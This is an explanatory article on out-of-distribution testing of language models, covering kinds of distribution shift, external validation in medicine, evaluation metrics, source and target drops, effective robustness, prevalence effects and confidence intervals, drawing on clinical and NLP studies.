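# Out-of-distribution testing of language models on realistic external sources

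## In-domain tests, out-of-distribution tests and the kinds of shift

Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing measures how well a machine-learning system performs on data that differ from the data its developers used to adapt it to a task (its development data). An in-domain test uses unseen records from the same source as the development data. For language models, which learn from huge bodies of text before they are adapted to a task, a realistic OOD test usually uses an external source, meaning a hospital, country, period or population that supplied none of the development data. The same model can perform very differently on the two kinds of test.

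Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, wanted a model that could pick out biased language in clinical notes. They took 1,015 short passages from notes on deliveries at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, and clinicians marked each passage as stigmatizing, privileging (favorable to the patient) or neutral. The researchers then fine-tuned GatorTron, a small language model pretrained on clinical text, on 60% of the passages. They chose its settings on another 20% and kept the last 20% for the test. On that last part the best version reached an F1 score of 0.957, where 1 is perfect. On 275 passages from discharge summaries at a Boston hospital, drawn from a research database called MIMIC-IV, the same model scored 0.660. (The paper's abstract speaks of a 44% drop, but the scores in its results table imply 31%.)

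The two tests used the same model but differed in hospital, specialty, label proportions and sampling. The New York passages came from obstetrics, and the Boston passages from a mix of inpatient and emergency care. In New York, 26.9% of passages were privileging and 18.7% stigmatizing, compared with 12.7% and 26.9% in Boston. The New York passages were a random draw, whereas in Boston the researchers took five passages for each of 55 keywords, so that rare keywords counted as much as common ones. Landi and colleagues conclude that specialty matters more than institution, but their data cannot separate the two because one hospital contributed a single specialty and the other a mixture. They nearly concede this in their limitations section.

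### Domains and shifts

To say more exactly what changed, it helps to treat a domain as a probability distribution. Write $x$ for an input (a passage, a chart, a contract) and $y$ for the right answer. A domain is then the joint distribution of inputs and answers, which has two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The joint distribution of inputs and answers is the product of $p(x)$, how common each input is, and $p(y \mid x)$, how likely each answer is for a given input. A test is in-domain if its data have the same joint distribution as the development data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) both sort shifts by which factor changes. Evaluators also need to watch $p(y)$, how common each answer is overall.

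| Shift | What changes | Clinical example | Legal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$, while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same | A second hospital treats older patients but diagnoses by the same criteria | A classifier built on software licenses receives leases, with the same test for a termination clause |
| Conditional shift | $p(y \mid x)$ | Two hospitals define sepsis differently, so the same chart is a case at only one of them | California voids a non-compete clause that Florida would enforce |
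| Change in how common each answer is | $p(y)$ | One patient in ten has the disease at a referral center, one in a hundred at a local clinic | One tribunal grants half of its appeals, another a tenth |

Names for these shifts vary between papers. Hupkes and colleagues call conditional shift "label shift", Tamang and colleagues call it "semantic shift", and many other authors use "label shift" only for a change in $p(y)$. It is therefore safer to identify the shift a paper means by its formula than by its name.

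A change in how common each answer is never comes alone, because $p(y)$ is just $p(y \mid x)$ averaged over the inputs. Suppose a disease becomes more common while the charts of sick patients, and of healthy ones, look as they did before. Bayes's rule then gives

$$\frac{p(\text{sick} \mid x)}{p(\text{healthy} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{sick})}{p(x \mid \text{healthy})} \times \frac{p(\text{sick})}{p(\text{healthy})}$$

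If the overall odds of disease double, the odds for any given chart double too. A patient with an ambiguous chart may therefore be unlikely to have the disease at the local clinic, while a patient with the same chart at the referral center is more likely than not to have it.

Covariate shift is less of a problem than conditional shift because a model that has truly learned the task could still get every answer right. Under conditional shift, a model that repeats what it learned at the old source is wrong at the new one, and Hupkes and colleagues doubt that it is clear what good generalization would be in that case. They suggest adding the missing context to the input. For example, "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara, and a model that receives the product category along with the review can tell which is meant. Similarly, a lawyer's model can be given the state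 along with a non-compete clause.

The kind of shift a test contains depends partly on what counts as the input. In the New York notes, "difficult" described the extraction of a baby, and the clinicians marked it as neutral. In the Boston notes, it described a patient who gave a poor account of his own illness, and they marked it as stigmatizing. If the input is the single word, the correct label changed between the two sets of notes, but if it is the whole passage, the inputs differ and the shift is a covariate shift.

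Shifts also differ in where they come from. A natural shift arises without an evaluator's intervention, such as the difference between two hospitals' notes. A synthetic shift is one that an evaluator makes on purpose. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) creates one by misspelling a chosen percentage of the words in a collection of simple machine-written stories, with one typo per word, so that the size of the shift can be controlled. Some shifts are intermediate, as when a researcher splits a natural collection so that all the long sentences land in the test set. The Boston test is mostly natural, though the researchers introduced the five-per-keyword sampling. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 619 generalization experiments in 2022 and found that almost half used natural shifts, but that very few studies checked whether results on artificial data predict results on natural data.

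### What "outside" means for a pretrained model

Test data for a classifier trained from scratch on one hospital's records are out-of-distribution (OOD) if they differ from those records, but a language model is trained in several stages, each with its own data. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines OOD separately for each stage. Each stage $k$ (pretraining, instruction tuning, later training on preferences, fine-tuning for a task) has its own distribution $\mathcal{D}^{(k)}$, and an input is OOD for that stage if it is unlikely under $\mathcal{D}^{(k)}$, for instance if its probability falls below some threshold. The same input can be OOD for one stage but not for another. The paper's example is a coding request in an unusual format, where pretraining covered the content but the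 instruction examples did not cover the format. A model that fails on this request has failed to follow an instruction, and more knowledge of programming would not help. Similarly, the Boston summaries lie outside GatorTron's fine-tuning data, but its pretraining data included clinical text, so they are not its first exposure to hospital prose.

Pretraining data are hard to use as a reference because developers often keep them secret, so an evaluator cannot say what is outside them. Hupkes and colleagues use the category "assumed shift" for studies that claim to test generalization without checking how the test data relate to the training data. They suspected that large, closed training corpora were the main reason this category's share was growing in the years before 2022. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that if pretraining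 included some of the test data, or text much like it, a drop in performance reflects the distance from the test data to the fine-tuning and pretraining data combined. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), pretraining makes many target domains more familiar, which is a real benefit, but it can also make a model look robust merely because the benchmark resembles the pretraining data.

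One way to ensure that test inputs are out of distribution is to control all the training data. The typo experiment did this by training a small model from scratch on stories that should contain no typos, so any misspelling would be new to it. This method works for a toy model, but it doesn't help a hospital evaluate a commercial system whose training data it doesn't control.

The hospital can usually get an account of the development data, which consists of any fine-tuning examples, the examples in the prompt, and the records used to tune the prompt and the decision threshold. This makes the development data the workable reference for deciding what counts as "outside". Overlap with the pretraining data is a separate problem, contamination, which an evaluator has to check for when choosing a source.

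### Does a generalist model have a home distribution at all?

Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that this framework is out of date for general-purpose models. They reason that developers trained a traditional medical model for one task on one bounded population, so its performance was bound to decay as patients changed, and it made sense to monitor each model for that decay. Developers don't train large language models for a particular clinical task or population. Nearly every clinical dataset is therefore out of distribution for these models, yet they can summarize a visit or answer a clinical question. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues conclude that distance from the training data predicts performance much less well than it used to, and that the remaining variation comes from prompts, aging knowledge, cultural change and the setting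 in which people use the model.

They propose monitoring capabilities instead of tasks. In their imagined example, a hospital uses one model to write summaries of hospital stays, drafts of visit notes and discharge instructions for patients. All three tasks depend on summarization, and in all three the model occasionally leaves out information, but too rarely to stand out in any one of them. Someone who pools the results can see that the errors occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and one fix works for all three.

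That argument supports pooling error reports, but it gives less reason to ignore where the data came from, because the deployed system is more than the pretrained model. Landi and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model, without any fine-tuning. With a plain instruction and the keyword, it scored 0.778 on the New York passages and 0.599 on the Boston ones. When they used an automatic method to choose better instructions and examples from the New York data, the New York score rose to 0.835, while the Boston score barely changed, at 0.592. The same procedure added about 0.15 in New York and 0.03 in Boston for Med42-70B, a model pretrained on clinical text. The intervals around these figures are wide, and the researchers measured the untuned New York scores on a somewhat larger set of passages. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if tuning fits a prompt to the place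 that supplied the data.

The same applies to the other components of a system that uses a language model. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing appendicitis in children, in which a language model extracts facts from a note and a conventional classifier uses them to estimate risk. Both groups of patients came from German institutions, and the paper warns that the classifier may need local validation, recalibration or a new threshold before it is used elsewhere.

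Kellogg and colleagues concede a good deal of this. They expect a language model to behave differently across populations in ways that are hard to predict, they would keep individual oversight for very high-risk uses, and they say that capability monitoring does not replace evaluation before deployment. If the differences are hard to predict, somebody has to measure them. Llama's untuned scores are a case in point: the Boston passages were harder for a model that had learned nothing from Mount Sinai's labels, so part of GatorTron's drop may have little to do with where its developers tuned it. (Separating these parts requires two further quantities, the source drop and the target drop.)

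### External validation

Medical statisticians were asking whether models work in new settings long before language models existed. They call such testing external validation, which Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, define as evaluation on people from a different location, time period or setting than the development data. Internal validation uses the same population. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, explain that internal validation assesses reproducibility, which machine-learning researchers call in-distribution generalization, and external validation assesses transferability, which they call out-of-distribution generalization. The word "validation" can cause confusion because a "validation set" in machine learning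 is the data developers use to tune a model, so it cannot be used to validate that model in the medical sense.

External testing is similar to OOD testing but not identical, because "external" refers to where the records came from, not how they are distributed. A hospital across town may have nearly the same patients. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits an external group into patients who resemble the development data and patients who do not. Poor results on the unfamiliar patients suggest that the model does not generalize well to new populations. Poor results on the familiar ones are more worrying, since the model should be able to handle those cases. If the model is staying at its original hospital, the unfamiliar patients serve as a stress test. They matter more if it is moving to the new hospital,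 where it will regularly be used on such patients.

Some studies also use the term "external validation" loosely. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, an appraisal of 80 studies of AI against drug-resistant infections, found seven that used "external validation" or "independent" to describe a random split of a single dataset, which is an in-domain test. Testing on later records from the same hospital counts as external under TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline for prediction models, but the appraisal rightly treats it as weaker evidence because it tests the model on a later period, not on a different population.

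### The basic metrics

For a task with a yes-or-no answer, such as predicting whether a patient will have a complication, accuracy is the share of all records that the system gets right. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged records that are true cases. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so a low value of either pulls it down. When there are three labels, as in the New York and Boston tests, researchers average the F1 scores for each label.

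All of these measures depend on the threshold above which the system predicts yes. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the system gives a random true case a higher score than a random non-case, and guessing gives 0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes precision over all levels of sensitivity, and guessing gives a value equal to the share of true cases. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. For example, about a fifth of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the complication.

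Some metrics change between sources even when the system distinguishes cases from non-cases equally well. *External Validation of Clinical Risk Scores and Machine Learning Models*, a study of heart complications after surgery, had a complication rate of 3.8% in its development data and 10.1% at the external source. If a classifier had a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9 at both, about 26% of the patients it flagged would have complications in the development data, compared with about 50% at the external source.

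| Per 1,000 patients | True cases | Cases flagged | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development source | 38 | 34 | 96 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| External source | 101 | 91 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

F1 rises by more than half, and it would fall as steeply if the change were reversed. Accuracy does not change, but it is a poor measure here because a system that always answered "no" would score 0.96 at the development source. AUROC is steadier, and *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) found that it barely changed as the share of true cases varied.

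Van Calster and colleagues disagree with researchers who prefer AUPRC when cases are rare, partly because AUPRC mixes the model's ability to rank patients with the rate of the disease. That seems a decisive objection when comparing two sources. They are more critical of F1, the only one of the 32 measures they examined that failed both of their criteria for a good measure. But AUROC also has a weakness. It depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave it unchanged. In the surgery study, every model underestimated the risk at the external source, an error that only a calibration check can reveal.

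Many language-model studies report only F1, often because the model returns a label without a probability. Comparing the label shares then helps show whether a drop in F1 reflects a loss of skill. For GatorTron the shares differed, but the model made so few errors in New York that reweighting them could explain only a small part of the fall in F1 from 0.957 to 0.660.

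## Measuring the gap between in-domain and out-of-distribution performance

GatorTron's F1 score was 0.297 lower in Boston than in New York. To find out how much of that drop came from testing the model outside the hospital that supplied its fine-tuning data, someone would have to fine-tune a second copy on Boston passages and test it in Boston too. A score of 0.92 would mean that most of the drop came from tuning the model elsewhere, while a score of 0.68 would mean that local tuning gained almost nothing and the drop mostly reflected the difficulty of the Boston passages.

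### Source drop and target drop

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, give this comparison exact terms. They start from three scores. The first letter stands for the place where developers adapted the system and the second for the place where evaluators tested it, with S for the source and T for the target:

- SS is the score of a system developed and tested at the source.
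- ST is the score of that same system at the target.
- TT is the score of a system developed and tested at the target.

Three differences follow:

$$\text{source drop} = SS - ST$$

$$\text{target drop} = TT - ST$$

$$\text{in-domain difference} = SS - TT$$

Adding the last two gives the first:

$$\text{source drop} = \text{target drop} + \text{in-domain difference}$$

The in-domain difference measures how much harder the target is than the source, even for a system developed on the target. It is part of every source drop, but it is not a failure of generalization because neither SS nor TT involves a move to new data.

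In a thought experiment by Calderon and colleagues, a system developed on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, so the source drop is 15 points for each move. A system developed on B scores 80 on B, and one developed on C scores 70 on C. The system from A is therefore 5 points worse than the local system on B and 5 points better than the local system on C, a difference the source drop doesn't show. They also consider a system developed on C that scores 85 on both A and B.

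| Shift | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop | In-domain difference | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 10 | Classic |
| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 | 20 | Observed |
| C to A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 | −20 | Unobserved |
| C to B | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 | −10 | No Challenge |

The scenario names depend only on the signs of the two drops. In the Classic scenario, the system does worse than it did in its original domain and worse than a local system would. In the Observed scenario, the evaluator sees a drop, but a local system would do no better. The Unobserved scenario is the easiest to miss, because the system's score rises after the move even though a local system would score higher still. In the No Challenge scenario, the system does better than it did in its original domain and better than a local system would.

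An imported system can beat a local one, which makes the target drop negative. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elementary mathematics and tested on graduate problems. It can solve the few warm-up problems in the graduate set, while a model trained on the graduate problems may learn nothing because they are too hard. Small negative target drops can also be noise. A local system may also do badly because it had less training data. If the source supplied 10,000 labeled records and the target 200, TT will be low and the target drop will make the imported system look better than it is. A fair TT needs the same base model, amount of data and tuning effort as SS.

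The right measure depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between buying a system and developing its own needs the target drop. To decide whether the system is good enough to use at all, the hospital needs ST, because a score of 75 may be too low for safe use even if a local system would have scored 70. The source drop shows how much the vendor's advertised score overstates the performance the hospital will get.

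### How the drops behave over many shifts

To get all three scores for every pair of domains, Calderon and colleagues needed labeled training data in every domain, which most benchmarks lack. They assembled seven tasks, including sentiment analysis, question answering and summarization, with five or six domains per task and equal amounts of training data in each. The sentiment task covers reviews of appliances, beauty products, books, games, software and airlines. They tested 21 models, fine-tuning the small ones, such as RoBERTa and T5, and prompting the large ones, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, with a few examples. They measured over 14,000 shifts, counting each combination of model, set-up, source and target separately. All of these models date from before 2025, so the scores are outdated, though the relations between the drops are probably less so.

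The average drop varied widely by task. The large version of RoBERTa lost an average of 0.3 points in question answering, 3 points in sentiment analysis and 24 points in aspect-based sentiment analysis, where the model has to judge the opinion on each feature of a product. Some drops were much larger than the average. In sentiment analysis, the worst source drop was 14 points and the worst target drop was 20.

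Prompted models had smaller drops, but a small drop doesn't by itself mean that a model performs well on new domains, since a model that scores poorly everywhere also has a small drop. On aspect-based sentiment, the best fine-tuned model averaged 74.4 in-domain and 47.2 across domains, compared with 51.0 and 47.9 for GPT-4. The two performed about equally across domains, and the fine-tuned model's drop was larger (27 points against 3) because its in-domain score was much higher.

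Because every domain served as both source and target, the average of SS equals the average of TT, and so the average source drop equals the average target drop. The target drop is therefore not a more lenient measure in general. What differs is the scatter. In all seven tasks, for fine-tuned and prompted models alike, source drops varied more from one shift to the next than target drops did. For fine-tuned models that generated questions, the standard deviation was 2.3 points for the source drop and 0.5 for the target drop. The algebra shows when to expect this. If SS and TT have the same variance, then

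$$\text{Var}(\text{source drop}) - \text{Var}(\text{target drop}) = 2\,[\text{Cov}(ST, TT) - \text{Cov}(ST, SS)]$$

The target drop is thus the steadier of the two exactly when a system's score in a new domain (ST) follows the difficulty of that domain (reflected in TT) more closely than it follows the system's score in its original domain (SS). This was usually the case. In question generation, for example, ST had a rank correlation of 0.95 with TT and −0.28 with SS.

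Calderon and colleagues conclude that a large source drop often reflects a move to a harder domain. In 12 of the 14 combinations of task and model type, the in-domain difference accounted for more than 70% of the variance in the source drop. The two exceptions were fine-tuned models in sentiment analysis (34%) and aspect-based sentiment analysis (27%), the tasks in which fine-tuned models lost the most performance on average. The finding therefore holds best where changing domain did little harm, and it does not justify dismissing a large drop without measuring TT.

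The paper recommends reporting both drops, or the target drop if only one is possible. That seems right for judging robustness, especially when the evaluator has picked only a few difficult targets, but evaluators usually can't compute the target drop. More recent work sometimes includes the local reference. For example, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared 81 fine-tuned models with models tuned on the OOD data.

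### When no locally trained system exists

A hospital with 300 labeled notes has enough to test a system but hardly enough to develop a competing one. Several references that are easier to obtain can replace TT, though each measures something slightly different.

With a prompted model, the evaluator can measure a target drop for the prompt by changing its examples. The model answers the hospital's test records first with examples from the source, then with the same number of local examples in the same format, and the drop is the difference in score. This requires a handful of labeled local records, which the evaluator has to keep out of the test. Calderon and colleagues found that examples from the right domain raised GPT-4's score by 0.5 points on average in sentiment analysis and about 3 points in aspect-based sentiment. A small difference means that a few local examples add little, but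 thousands of local records might still help.

Human performance is another possible reference. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 21 language models on 15 OOD datasets for common language tasks and hired annotators to label 1,000 records from each dataset. The annotators received instructions and a few examples from the in-domain data only, to put them in the same position as the models. They averaged 81.3%. The best model, ELECTRA-large, averaged 74.6%, down from 89.2% in-domain. If the human score is treated as what was attainable, the model fell short by 6.7 points, less than half of its 14.6-point drop from in-domain performance. The method still works, although these models are long out of date.

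The human score is not quite TT, because the annotators had no training on the target either. Some of their errors may come from labeling conventions they had never seen, and others may be errors in the official labels. In a clinical test, the natural comparison would be with a second clinician at the external hospital who labels the same notes without seeing the first clinician's labels. The human score is not much use as a ceiling once a model exceeds it.

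The evaluator can also run an untuned model on both sources, as Landi and colleagues did with Llama-3.3-70B. With a plain instruction, it scored 0.179 lower in Boston than in New York. After the researchers tuned the prompt on New York data, it scored 0.243 lower. The 0.064 difference is a rough estimate of the tuning gain that did not carry over to Boston. Using the untuned model's 0.179 as the in-domain difference for GatorTron would leave a target drop of about 0.12 out of 0.297. That is closer to a guess, because it assumes that the Boston passages are equally hard for two very different models and that pretraining didn't favor either hospital's style.

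If none of these references is available, the target drop still has an upper limit because no local system can score above 100%. An imported system that scores 84% has a target drop of at most 16 points.

### Comparing models: effective robustness

Evaluators often want to know which of several models is most robust, but the drop from in-domain to OOD performance is a poor measure of this. Better models tend to score higher both in-domain and OOD, so a model may have a high OOD score because it performs unusually well on new data, or just because it is good at the task.

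Effective robustness, which *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) applied to image models, separates the two. The evaluator tests many baseline models in-domain and OOD, fits a trend, and then asks how far a given model lies above or below it. In the notation of Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, the OOD accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with in-domain accuracy $x$ is

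$$\beta(x) = \text{expit}(w\,\text{logit}(x) + b)$$

where $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, expit is its inverse, and $w$ and $b$ come from the fit. The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1. This makes sense because going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{ood}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{id}}(f))$$

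Suppose the fit gives $w = 1$ and $b = -1$. Model P scores 95% in-domain and 86% OOD, and model Q scores 90% and 80%.

| Model | In-domain | OOD | Source drop | OOD predicted by trend | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 86 | 9 | 87.5 | −1.5 |
| Q | 90 | 80 | 10 | 76.8 | +3.2 |

P has the smaller drop, but Q has the higher effective robustness. A hospital should still choose P because it gets more of the new records right. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether Q's training method might also help a stronger model.

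The measure only makes sense if OOD accuracy follows a trend with in-domain accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 image models of many kinds and plotted the two accuracies against each other on a similarly stretched scale. For several shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. In-domain accuracy explained 99.5% of the variance in OOD accuracy for models trained on a standard photo collection and tested on a careful reproduction of it, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

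Tissue slides from a new hospital were an exception. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The hospitals stained and imaged their slides differently. These were small image models, so the numbers don't carry over to text, but it is uncomfortable that the linear trend did not hold in the case most like moving a clinical system to a new hospital.

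Language models of the same period showed a similar trend. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022), Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues tested over 350 models, most of them adapted using questions about Wikipedia articles. They tested the models on those kinds of questions and on 15 other datasets, including news, exam questions and medical articles. Fully fine-tuned models followed the same trend between in-domain and OOD scores whatever their architecture, and two training methods meant to improve robustness made no noticeable difference. Models that answered from a prompt alone, without fine-tuning, had much higher OOD scores than that trend predicted. The best fine-tuned model and the best model with examples in its prompt had similar OOD scores, although the fine-tuned model was more than 10 points ahead on the Wikipedia questions.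 For GPT-style models, effective robustness fell as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

Awadalla and colleagues also found little relation between a model's size and its effective robustness, whereas Calderon and colleagues found that larger fine-tuned models tended to have smaller drops. Both findings can be true because, as a larger model moves up the trend line, the gap between its in-domain and OOD scores may shrink even if its OOD score is no higher than the line predicts.

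Comparing prompted and fine-tuned models this way can mislead, as Shi and colleagues showed with image models. They compared models trained on ImageNet, a labeled photo collection, with models trained on captioned photos from YFCC. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the in-domain test, but the ranking reversed when the in-domain test came from YFCC. Each group scored low on the test from the other group's training collection, so the trend predicted a low OOD score for it and made its actual OOD score look robust. Shi and colleagues instead predict OOD accuracy from two in-domain tests at once, one for each training set. In a similar comparison between ImageNet and a smaller photo collection, this method cut the ImageNet models' average advantage on one OOD test from 3.9 points to 0.6.

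The same objection applies in part to the question-answering results, since the Wikipedia questions were in-domain only for models trained on them. When a company keeps a commercial model's training data secret, nobody outside the company can build the matching in-domain test. It is safer to compute effective robustness among versions of one base model, or among systems adapted on the same records.

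### When higher in-domain accuracy predicts worse results

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pose a more serious challenge to the line. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, they argue that it often results from averaging. A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps a model predict in the source data but not elsewhere, such as a link between daylight and a certain animal in photographs from one camera. A model that exploits the pattern scores better in-domain and worse on the OOD records where the pattern fails. If the other OOD records are numerous or varied enough, the average hides the worse score.

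For each dataset they trained hundreds or thousands of models, recorded which OOD records each model got right, and searched for large subsets in which models with higher in-domain accuracy did worse. On chest X-rays from an external hospital, the correlation between in-domain and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all images but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000, about three-quarters of the total. In a collection of online comments that models had to classify as toxic or not, a subset containing about half of the records also had a negative correlation.

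To test whether the subsets were merely a product of a long search, the researchers checked them on models that had played no part in it. They also showed that random subsets kept the positive correlation, while the records that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. The X-ray subset had some medical meaning, since it had more patients with certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs. Still, an algorithm assembled it as a worst case, and no hospital will receive such a group of patients. The text models were also old, ranging from BERT to GPT-2.

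Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between in-domain and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. According to *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, popular benchmarks show a positive correlation because they lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. An evaluator choosing between systems should therefore test all of them on the external source, not just the one with the best in-domain score. Reporting the results by patient group or document type also helps.

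### When prevalence changes and the model doesn't

As in the example of heart complications after surgery, a change in how common the cases are can move precision and F1 by itself. Write $\pi$ for prevalence, the share of records that are true cases. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)}$$

If a system has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 at both the source and the target, its precision falls from about 0.82 to 0.45 when the share of records that are cases falls from 10% at the source to 2% at the target.

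The fall is real for the clinicians who have to read the alerts, more than half of which are now false. But retraining on local data may not help much. A local system with the same sensitivity and specificity would also have a precision of 0.45, so the target drop is zero and the whole source drop of 0.37 is in-domain difference. (A local developer might well pick a stricter threshold for a rarer condition, but the hospital can do that with the imported system too.)

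To remove the effect of prevalence, an evaluator can put the source's sensitivity and specificity into the formula together with the target's prevalence. For the system above, this gives an expected precision of 0.45 at the target. If the measured precision were 0.38, only the remaining difference of 0.07 would need another explanation. The same calculation is worth doing when researchers have balanced a test set by hand. If half of the records were cases, this system would have a precision of 0.98, which it would never reach in a clinic.

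The formula doesn't guarantee that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they often change. For example, patients at a referral center may be sicker and easier to recognize. The evaluator should measure sensitivity and specificity at the target and use the formula to see how much of the change in precision they explain.

### How uncertain is a gap?

A test set is a sample, and another sample from the same hospital would give a somewhat different score. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation for language models. If a system gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent records right, the standard error of its accuracy is

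$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the difference between scores on two separate sets of records, the squared errors add:

$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$$

If a system scores 90% on 1,000 in-domain records and 84% on 200 external ones, the standard errors are 0.95 and 2.59 points, and the standard error of the gap is 2.76 points. The source drop is 6 points, with a 95% interval (plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) from about 0.6 to 11.4 points. The data are about equally consistent with a drop that hardly matters and one large enough to rule out deployment.

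Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the smaller, external set. Doubling the in-domain records to 2,000 would narrow the interval only to between 0.8 and 11.2, while doubling the external records to 400 would narrow it to between 2 and 10. An evaluator who can afford 200 more labels should therefore use them on external records.

Target drops have an advantage here, because both systems answer the same records. Miller recommends taking the difference record by record, which removes the part of the noise that comes from some records being easy for everyone:

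$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two systems' scores on individual records. If the imported system scores 84% and a local one 88% on the same 200 records, the unpaired calculation gives a target drop of 4 points, plus or minus 6.8. With a correlation of 0.5, the paired calculation gives plus or minus 4.8. That is still too wide to show that the local system is better, but a somewhat larger test could do it.

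These formulas assume independent records, and clinical and legal records often aren't. One patient may have ten notes, and a model that misreads the patient's history in one may misread it in all ten. The remedy is to add up the deviations from the mean within each cluster (here, each patient) before squaring them. Apart from a small correction, the clustered standard error is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

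where $s_{i,c}$ is the score on record $i$ of cluster $c$ and $\bar{s}$ is the overall mean. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered error was three times the naive one. An evaluator who ignores clusters may therefore report a gap as firmly established when it isn't.

A language model that samples its answers can answer the same record differently each time, so it helps to run each record several times and average the scores, but the repeated answers still count as one record. F1 for a whole test set is not an average of scores on single records, so the simple formula doesn't apply. The usual solution is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a sample of patients at random with replacement, recalculates F1 for each sample, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. These calculations aren't difficult, but *evalci*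 (2026), which presents a software library for them, says evaluation scores are still largely reported without error bars.

### Why one hospital is a sample of one

An interval also has to refer to a population. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidance, summarized in NIST's *New Report*, that distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population is larger because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of it. The same reasoning applies to hospitals. An interval from 200 Boston records describes similar records in Boston, but estimating how a system will do at other hospitals requires a sample of hospitals, and Boston is only a single draw.

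If an evaluator treats each hospital as a cluster but has data from only one hospital, the deviations from the mean cancel out and the clustered formula gives a standard error of zero. The result is still uncertain, because the data contain no information about how hospitals differ.

Suppose that a system's true accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of $\tau$. With $H$ hospitals and $n$ independent records from each, the variance of the average score, as an estimate for hospitals in general, is approximately

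$$\frac{\tau^2}{H} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Hn}$$

More records shrink only the second term. The table assumes an accuracy of 84% and a $\tau$ of 5 points.

| Hospitals | Records from each | 95% margin for these hospitals | 95% margin for hospitals in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | ±5.1 | ±11.0 |
| 1 | 10,000 | ±0.7 | ±9.8 |
| 10 | 20 | ±5.1 | ±6.0 |
| 10 | 200 | ±1.6 | ±3.5 |

An evaluator learns more about hospitals in general from 200 records spread over ten hospitals than from 10,000 records from one. In practice $\tau$ is unknown, and an evaluator with one external hospital can't estimate it, so they couldn't calculate even the 9.8-point margin without evidence from elsewhere. Ten hospitals give only a rough estimate of $\tau$, so the margins should be somewhat wider than the table shows.

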